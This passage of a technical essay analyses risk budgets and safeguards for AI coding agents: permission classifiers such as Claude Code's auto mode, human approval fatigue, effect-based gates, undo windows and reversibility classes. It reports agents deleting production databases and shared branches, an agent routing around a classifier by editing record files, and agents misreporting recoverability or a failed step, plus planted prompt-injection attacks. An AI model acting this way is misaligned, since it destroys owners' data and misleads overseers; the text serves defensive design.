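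Irreversible actions therefore need a second check before they run, such as a person who confirms each message to an outside address. This check may miss at most 24.5 percent of the harmful actions that the gate let through. Without it, the gate would have to miss no more than 4.2 percent of harmful irreversible actions.

For reversible actions, the company has to both notice the damage before the undo window closes and successfully reverse it in at least 97.3 percent of cases. If the two steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 98.6 percent of the time. A backup system that always restores the data would still fall short if the company noticed only 95 percent of harmful deletions in time.

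The equal split is only a starting point. The owner could give one stream a larger share if its safeguards are harder to improve.

| Share of the budget for irreversible actions | Second check may miss at most | Detection and restoration must succeed in at least |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 12.2% | 96.0% |
| One half | 24.5% | 97.3% |
| Three quarters | 36.7% | 98.7% |

One loss every 24 months is an average, but owners may mistake it for a promise of two years without a loss. If losses occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one within 24 months is 63 percent. An owner who wants a 90 percent chance of two years without a loss needs an average of one loss in about 19 years, which is almost ten times stricter.

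### Why the two streams need separate budgets

With the gate alone, irreversible actions cause 0.085 losses a month, or about one every 12 months. That is twice the whole budget, so the company would exceed it even if it repaired every reversible error perfectly. Backups, for example, cannot undo a message that has already reached a stranger. Karim and colleagues apply the same principle in their calculation, where a control reduces the risk only of the failure paths on which it acts.

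A designer who combined the streams could easily miss this. If there are five harmful actions a month and 17 percent pass the gate, 0.85 a month get through. To meet the budget of 0.0417, the company would apparently have to repair 95.1 percent of them. But if it repaired 95.1 percent of the reversible errors, about 0.037 of those would remain each month, along with all 0.085 irreversible ones. The company would then suffer a severe loss about every eight months instead of every 24.

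### How much the result depends on the inputs

Of the 15 fuel-storage analyses that Chambers and colleagues examined, only one tested how its conclusion changed with the inputs, and it varied a single input. The table below shows how the conclusion of the worked example changes with its inputs. Each row changes one figure and keeps the other safeguards at exactly their required performance.

| Change | Losses per month | One loss about every |
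|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 24 months |
| The gate misses 30%, not 17% | 0.074 | 14 months |
| The gate misses 81% | 0.199 | 5 months |
| There is no gate | 0.245 | 4 months |
| The second check misses 50%, not 24.5% | 0.063 | 16 months |
| Detection and restoration succeed in 90% of cases, not 97.3% | 0.097 | 10 months |
| The agent attempts ten harmful actions a month, not five | 0.083 | 12 months |
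| One in nine harmful actions believed reversible is not | 0.124 | 8 months |

The confidence interval from the original 52-case test extends to a miss rate of 30 percent, so the true rate could be that high. At that rate, staying within the budget would require the second check to miss no more than 13.8 percent, and detection and restoration to succeed in at least 98.5 percent of cases. A cautious designer would adopt these requirements from the start.

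The 81 percent figure comes from another test, which the section on gating covers. At that rate the gate is only slightly better than no gate. The British guide warns that manufacturers may have measured their equipment's performance in ideal conditions and that the equipment can do considerably worse on a real site, so it prefers data from the operation under review. A gate's miss rate measured on somebody else's agent is suspect for the same reason.

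Incomplete coverage raises the effective miss rate too. If 10 percent of harmful actions never reach the gate, and the gate misses 17 percent of the rest, about 25 percent get through. Kaindl and Kramer point out that a learned classifier can fail because the computer fails, as well as by giving a wrong answer. A gate's miss rate should therefore also count harmful actions the agent takes while the gate is out of service.

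The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. If a backup is unusable, an action that looked reversible can't be undone, and it will have run without the second check. In the example, sending 0.5 actions a month to the wrong stream triples the rate of loss.

### When no credible figure exists

When nobody can name a tolerable rate of loss, the engineers can calculate the rate each affordable design would produce and ask those who would suffer the losses what rate they would accept. Most people will find it easier to judge "one severe loss every five months" than to propose a number themselves. If the harm is purely financial and falls on the owner, the agent's savings set an upper limit on the rate. A loss of $240,000 every 24 months costs an average of $10,000 a month, so an agent that saves less than that is not worth running at that rate. This reasoning doesn't work for a loss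 that would bankrupt the company, because the company would not survive long enough for the average to matter.

A team setting an error budget may not know the AI component's error rate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that past failures may not predict future ones when AI capabilities advance quickly. A team that replaces its agent with a newer model has to measure the error rate again, because until then it is only guessing that the old budget still applies.

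Process engineers limit how much credit a safeguard can receive when the evidence for it is weak. Under the European standard that the British guide follows, analysts cannot claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, even if its records look better. When a layer shares parts with the control system whose failure started the accident, the guide lets analysts claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and only if they can show sufficient independence. Designers of AI systems could adopt similar limits for gates with little test data. If they gave the gate in the example no credit, the second check would have to miss no more than 4.1 percent of harmful irreversible actions, and the company would have to detect and repair about 99.5 percent of the reversible ones.

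If the system can't meet those requirements, the owner can withdraw the agent's permission to take irreversible actions. In the example, the whole budget would then be available for reversible errors. With the gate still missing 17 percent, the required success rate for detection and restoration would fall from 97.3 to 94.6 percent. The owner would also no longer need to estimate the second check's miss rate, which is hard to measure because so few irreversible errors occur.

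## Gating actions before they run

The worked example treated the gate's 17 percent miss rate as fixed. A designer can lower it by making the gate stricter, but a stricter gate also stops more harmless actions. The right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### When to stop an action

Suppose an action is harmful with probability p. Let c be the cost of stopping a harmless action, such as the time someone spends sorting it out, and let L be the loss if a harmful action runs. Letting the action run costs pL on average. Stopping it costs (1 − p)c on average, because the stop is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Stopping is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

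p > c / (c + L)

If a false block costs $2 and a harmful action costs $2,000, the gate should block any action whose probability of harm is above 2/2,002, or about 0.1 percent. It should therefore stop an action that is 99.8 percent likely to be harmless. If the harmful action would cost $200,000, the threshold falls to about 0.001 percent. The loss is smaller when the company can reliably undo the action, so the threshold can be higher.

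The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the gate's estimates are ten times too low, it will let through actions with a true risk of almost 1 percent. Each of these saves $2 but costs nearly $20 on average. Poor calibration can put the cutoff in the wrong place even when the gate ranks every action correctly by risk. Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities. By the rule of three, a team needs about 3,000 labelled actions from a group, none of them harmful, to show that the group's risk is below 0.1 percent.

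Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried this approach on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Turan compared cut-offs, with a penalty of 1 for sending a safe action to a person and 50 for letting one of the most dangerous actions run. The policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything to a person, because the scores separated safe from dangerous actions poorly. Turan did not test whether the scores were calibrated.

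Many gates return only "allow" or "block", not a probability. Their designers can still measure how often each gate wrongly allows or wrongly blocks actions at each available setting, and choose the setting whose errors do the least total harm.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes auto mode, in which a language model acting as a classifier decides instead of the user. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

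As described in March, auto mode sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions covered by the user's own "always allow" rules | Run without a check |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | Run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Go to the classifier |

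Auto mode sets aside any "always allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it flags the action, the same model processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the step-by-step reasoning, which takes more time and compute, runs only on the few that don't.

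In both stages, the classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, disabling logs or deploying to production. It also judges whether the user authorised the action. In one internal incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block that deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

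The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. An agent that wrongly believes a database is a disposable copy would give that as its reason for deleting it, and a classifier that read the explanation might accept it. Leaving out the explanations makes the classifier less likely to repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic also removes tool results because they can contain instructions planted by an attacker.

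The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of harmful actions when it received both kinds of text. A version that received only the commands had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that job in a search or made up the ID.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". A false block then usually leads to one retry instead of a halted session. This lowers c in the formula, so the gate can be stricter.

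Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If an agent tries three versions of it, and each has an independent 17 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass 43 percent of the time. Auto mode therefore hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In runs with no user present, it originally ended the process at that point, but Anthropic has since changed it to keep the action blocked and let the agent continue working.

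### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the false-block rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the miss rate on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. An employee had either refused each of the 52 at the time or flagged it later. The table applies both rates, and the costs of $2 and $2,000 from above, to the worked example, in which an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and five are harmful.

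| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False blocks per month | about 850 | about 40 |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed per month | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Total cost per month | $2,360 | $1,780 |

The second stage releases about 810 harmless actions a month and, on average, about one harmful action every two months. A released action therefore has a 0.064 percent chance of being harmful, which is below the 0.1 percent threshold, so at these costs it is right to let these actions run. If a harmful action cost more than about $3,100, it would be cheaper to stop them. A company that builds its own gate could use only the strict first stage for actions that could cause large losses, and both stages for the rest. The $3,100 figure is uncertain because the gap between the two stages' miss rates comes from only five or six of the 52 cases.

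In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

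### How well people do the same job

A person could instead approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

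The testers also got worse as they went on, a decline known as approval fatigue. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own. Developers might be more careful with their own systems, although they approve 97 percent of prompts there too. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a prompt.

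The counts also show that these testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Adding a tester behind the classifier would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. In the worked example, the second check on irreversible actions may miss at most 24.5 percent of what passes the gate, whereas these testers missed 95 percent of the commands that the classifier had missed.

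People did much better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

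Participants who wrote rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Approving each action therefore stopped about 60 percent, at least as much as automated review, but these participants had only 18 decisions to make and had practised on examples first. The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in the rule-writing group, 133 had a person's approval.

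*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. What a prompt shows matters too. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, approves whatever code is in that script.

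Turan modelled how reviewer fatigue should affect the number of prompts a gate sends. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. When the gate sends this reviewer 72 percent of the 125 test actions, 22 percent of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 39 percent when it sends all of them. This result follows from the assumed decline, which no one has fitted to data from real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did become less reliable, but their reliability started at 17 percent rather than the 100 percent assumed in the simulation.

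For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Given its testers' poor results, this advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough to get real attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, proposes a suitable division: low-risk actions run automatically, risky ones need approval, and certain others are never allowed. An owner who relies on a person to approve the risky actions should measure that person's miss rate, as for any other gate.

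### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files and code branches. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when jobs with similar names belong to other people. Each request has a fixed list of what the agent may change. The agent attempted 253 state-changing actions, and 142 affected something not on the list.

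| | All actions | Reached the classifier | Bypassed it as file edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing actions | 253 | 160 | 93 |
| Forbidden actions | 142 | 91 | 51 |
| Forbidden actions allowed | 115 (81.0%) | 64 (70.3%) | 51 (100%) |
| Permitted actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 0 of 42 |

The classifier never received 36.8 percent of the actions. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file or cancelling a job, it often edited the file where the test system kept its records. This had the same effect, but auto mode treated it as an ordinary edit inside the project. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the gate. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but it helps less when a project file controls a live system, because the harm may be done before anyone reviews the edit.

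A gate placed where the effect occurs, such as on the database server, covers every route to that effect. Railway had a delay that could have saved PocketOS's data, but it covered only the dashboard. Human approval also has coverage gaps. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

**Accuracy.** In this test, the classifier blocked 30 percent of the forbidden actions it received and 32 percent of the permitted ones, about the same as blocking three actions in ten at random. Better coverage alone would not have made the gate effective. If the classifier had also received the file edits and missed the same share of them, the overall miss rate would still have been 70 percent.

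These results are consistent with Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate, because a gate's miss rate depends on which harmful actions reach it, and the two tests used very different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions from ordinary work that someone had noticed were wrong. In the stress test, a forbidden action could differ from a permitted one only in whose job it cancelled. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload and warn against applying their figure to ordinary use.

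A designer therefore needs to know how often the agent will meet each kind of case. If one in ten of its harmful actions resembles those in the stress test and the rest resemble Anthropic's, the overall miss rate is about 23 percent. If half resemble those in the stress test, the rate is 49 percent.

### Telling the gate what is allowed

Much of the difficulty in the stress test came from missing information. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents' gates approved between 54 and 93 percent of the forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example,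 if neither source mentioned that the agent could delete only the user's own files, no gate could have enforced that rule reliably, however good its model.

Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. They reran each gate on the same recorded actions.

| Gate | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
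|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Making a gate stricter normally trades one kind of error for the other, but here both fell. Switching to stronger models did not achieve this. The sentence also helped the agents themselves, which attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with it. These are best-case results, because the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key. Real users will leave things out, and some of the limits belong in a permanent policy instead of each request.

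The decision to allow or block an action still has to follow a clear rule. In one run, Codex's gate rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them anyway, usually because their effects seemed small or reversible.

Examples can also make the rules clearer. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 models on agent actions covered by 28 rules. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover raised the share of caught violations by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. For one model, it also cut the share of harmless actions interrupted from 30.6 to 4.8 percent. The actions were synthetic, and Beno works for Agent Approve, whose name suggests a commercial interest in such gates.

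### Judging the effects instead of the command

Even with clear rules, the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. The command "make clean", for example, runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains. In one project that might delete temporary files, and in another the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a gate called CAPER that runs the command first and judges the result. It works in four steps:

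1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works, with its network access switched off.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens, but holds back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted network connections, output and any passwords or keys that the command read. A separate language model compares this report with the user's request.
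4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, but the script also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. CAPER restored the database, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

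Wu and colleagues tested CAPER against six existing systems on two benchmarks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a request does harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys files. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin counts as a false block.

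| | SABER: tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext: dangerous tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode's design | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The second and third rows are the fairest to compare, because both used Claude Code with the same agent model and the same judge model. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rather than the model Anthropic uses, so the second row does not measure the accuracy of auto mode as sold.

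In a further experiment, CAPER's judge could distinguish the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks from their safe twins only when it had the report of observed effects. Without the report, it let 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the judge still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins.

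The extra delay is only about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, on top of the few seconds the judge takes. The main limit is that a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment. CAPER can show that a command tried to contact another computer, but not what would have happened there. It also checks only shell commands, so the file edits that bypassed auto mode would bypass CAPER too. An attacker could also write a tool that is harmless in the sandbox and does its damage later.

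Observed effects also can't replace a clear rule. A report that the agent deleted Alice's file helps only if the gate has a rule on whether the agent may delete Alice's files. Yang and colleagues tested this on their recorded actions, using the same checking procedure with several models. Without stated limits, adding the results of the agent's earlier tool calls changed the miss rate little, from 58 to 62 percent. With stated limits, adding them cut the miss rate from 9 to 2 percent.

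### Do gates respect valid permission?

A gate could score well on many safety tests by blocking every refund or deletion. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, designed a test that such a gate would fail. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the action the same, including the amount and the recipient, and changes only the evidence of permission. The action is allowed in two versions of each scenario and forbidden in the other two. For instance, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. Three security experts labelled every version.

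Two of the eight gates tested on 40 of the scenarios made the right decision in all 160 cases. They were Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was built to apply written policies. The worst gate, a filter designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. So a capable model can follow permissions when it is given the evidence, which is consistent with the finding that the failures in the stress test came largely from unstated rules.

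A team that counts only blocked actions can mistake a faulty gate for a strict and effective one. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model for a detailed, structured review, it stopped almost all of the forbidden actions. But in one run, 58 of the 80 forbidden actions were stopped only because the software could not read the model's answer, and the gate also blocked 70 of the 80 lawful actions. Forcing the answer into a fixed format made every decision readable, and the number of lawful actions completed rose from 10 to 71.

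The researchers also tested combinations of gates on 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer caught that one but rejected 171 permitted requests that the first had approved. If each false block costs $2 and each harmful action costs $2,000, the second reviewer looks worthwhile, since it prevents a $2,000 loss for $342.

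But 37 percent of the requests in the benchmark were forbidden, compared with 0.05 percent of actions in the worked example. At the same error rates, the second reviewer in the worked example would cause about 2,200 extra false blocks a month, costing about $4,500, and would prevent an average of $22 in losses.

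## Making actions reversible

In the worked example, the gate misses 17 percent of harmful actions, and the company has to undo nearly all of the reversible ones afterwards. Most of the preparation has to happen before the agent acts, because an undo command can't restore data that nobody saved.

### What counts as undoing an action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

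- The system recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever took the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log may contain all the values an agent overwrote, yet give the agent no way to restore them. Deleting a public post removes the text, but people may already have read it.

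When a company can't restore the exact earlier state, it can sometimes compensate by taking a further action that leads to an acceptable state with a known, limited loss. A shop that charges a customer twice can refund the second payment, but the refund doesn't cancel an overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give two more examples: sending a correction after a mistaken email, and cancelling a ticket for a fee. They prove that once an agent has acted, no better planner or model can avoid such losses. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it shows that designers have to change the tools to reduce these losses, for example by adding a cancel function to a booking service or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

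### Ways to keep an undo path open

A snapshot is a copy of whatever an action is about to change. The software has to take the snapshot before the action runs so that it can write the copy back if the action was a mistake. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software from Amazon that does this for files. Before a file tool writes anything, L3M saves the old contents in the storage of Git, a version-control system. At the end of each turn it groups that turn's saves, so a user can later rewind to any turn and restore every file changed since. If a snapshot fails, Waghmare and Sufi's software stops treating the action as restorable.

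A storage system can keep old versions of everything, whichever program made the change. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends several such methods from databases, including logs that record each operation before it runs, and append-only records, where a correction is added as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

**Staging and delay.** *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) has the agent work on a shadow copy of the data and holds outgoing actions, such as messages, in an outbox. The software checks the whole sequence before it applies the changes to the real data and releases the messages, so an error caught at this point has not reached any outsider. But an agent can't get a reply to a message still in the outbox, so some tasks have to release messages early. Railway's dashboard uses a simpler version, which Abdelwahab explains. It collects changes in a list that the user can review and applies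 them only when the user deploys them.

**Compensating transactions.** This method comes from database research. Long transactions held on to database resources and delayed shorter ones, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting each long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, that other work could run between. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the completed steps. Suppose a travel agent's software books a flight, books a hotel, and then charges the customer's card. If the charge fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

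SagaLLM adapts sagas to AI agents. It prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR*. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also requires explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be compensated. It warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

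A saga starts its compensating actions when a step fails, but when an agent makes a mistake, the step usually succeeds. For example, a command to delete the wrong database runs without error, so a person or a downstream check has to notice the mistake and start the reversal.

Sometimes the software can't tell whether an action happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a web service may have acted even if it returns an error message. If a payment went through but the agent received an error, a retry could charge the customer twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes the same danger when an agent restarts and repeats earlier actions. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

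### How long the undo window has to be

An undo window must be long enough for someone to notice an error, decide what to do and reverse it. If an agent deletes a Railway volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, for example, the 48-hour window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday. If nobody notices the deletion until 9 a.m. on Monday, the window would have to last at least 63 hours, plus the time to decide and act.

A designer who has measured how long errors go unnoticed can calculate the window. Suppose an unnoticed error is equally likely to come to light in every hour. If people take m hours on average to notice, and d hours to decide and reverse, then a window of W hours is long enough for this share of errors:

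1 − e^(−(W − d)/m)

The table assumes that deciding and reversing take two hours. In the worked example, the company had to notice about 98.6 percent of errors in time.

| Average time to notice | Share noticed in time with a 48-hour window | Window needed for 98.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | over 99.9% | 28 hours |
| 12 hours | 97.8% | 53 hours |
| 24 hours | 85.3% | 104 hours |

Faster detection therefore helps as much as a longer window. Halving the average time to notice almost halves the window the company needs.

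An undo window can also close without anyone choosing its length. L3M's saved files, for example, last only until Git's routine clean-up removes them.

### A deleted course database

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while using Claude Code to set up a different website. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev gives a detailed account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata.

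Both projects used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform, and then ran Terraform's "destroy" command. Grigorev saw the agent propose the command but let it run, because removing the duplicates with the tool that had created them sounded logical.

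The database's automated backups did not help at first. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, had made a snapshot at 2 a.m. that day, but the deletion request also covered the snapshots. Grigorev noticed the outage at about 11 p.m. and could find no usable copy. AWS support then found a snapshot that did not appear in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the database's tables contained 1,943,200 rows.

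The data survived because AWS still had a copy outside the customer's control. Grigorev could not restore it himself, so the recovery met Waghmare and Sufi's condition on recorded state but not their condition on authority. He had to pay for faster support and wait, and for part of that time he did not know whether the data still existed.

PocketOS was similarly lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the company at first believed its data and backups were unrecoverable, but Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as hardware failure, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used.

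In both cases, one request removed the customer's access to the data and its backups. A backup meant to protect against an agent's mistakes needs to be inaccessible with the agent's credentials. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, has switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and runs an automatic restore test every day. He also reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

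People should not rely on the agent to judge what is recoverable. Vanlightly describes a 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. In another case, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder but continued as if it had succeeded. It then destroyed a user's files by trying to move them there. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder.

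### When undoing a mistake destroys later work

By the time someone notices an error, other people may have built on the changed data. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file, with and without a later edit by a colleague. One, a three-way merge, compares a snapshot from before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's change.

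| Recovery method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole snapshot | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put back the snapshot only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Restores the file | Stops and keeps the current file | Stops and keeps the current file |
| Three-way merge | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Stops and keeps the current file |

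Each result was the same for all four small test files. When a method stops, the agent's mistake remains and a person has to fix it.

Undoing an agent's action can destroy work done after it. If an agent creates a database table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table also deletes the row. The database then matches its original state exactly, so the recovery would pass a test that checks only for a match. A proper test also has to check that later work survives. Long undo windows increase the risk because they leave more time for later work to accumulate.

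Documented undo commands can also be incomplete. In Git, a developer merging two lines of work can pause before completing the merge, and Git stores markers showing that it is pending. If an agent makes a commit at this point, it completes the merge. The documented way to undo the commit, a "soft reset", restored the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but not the markers. Without them, Git would record the next commit as an ordinary change rather than a merge. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally labelled Git's commit tool as exactly restorable, but that label needs an exception for this case.

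Whether an action is reversible can depend on the browser. When the researchers closed a tab containing unsaved text in a plain form, reopening it restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a gate that requires approval for an action depending on how reversible it is. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software.

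| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Read from a database | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Act, then notify | Commit code in Git | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Create a database table | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Reset Git's list of changes to commit | 39 |
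| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without authorisation | Run a query that changes a database | 115 |

These are starting labels. A private file edit can move to R1 if the system confirms that it has saved the old version, but a backup can't lower the class of an action that discloses information. Any tool without a label counts as R4 unless trusted information about it supports a lower class.

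Many tools come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the classes differed from their own labels for 118. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 of these tools and a looser one for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the gate requires approval. The hints alone would skip approval for 20 tools where the researchers' labels require it, and require it for 41 where the labels do not. The hints and labels disagree partly because the hints cannot express compensation.

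The researchers' labels may be wrong too. The researchers drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Sufi rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft on 75. Of the 31 tools labeled exactly restorable in the draft, Sufi kept that label for only one and moved the other 30 to worse classes. The review was not independent, but it gives designers good reason to test a claim of exact restoration before relying on it.

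### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also checked when different gates would have asked for approval in 2,158 recorded agent runs. An attacker had planted instructions for the agent in 949 of the runs, and the benchmark recorded the attacker's goal as achieved in 47 of those. The researchers could link the attack to a particular action in 29 runs.

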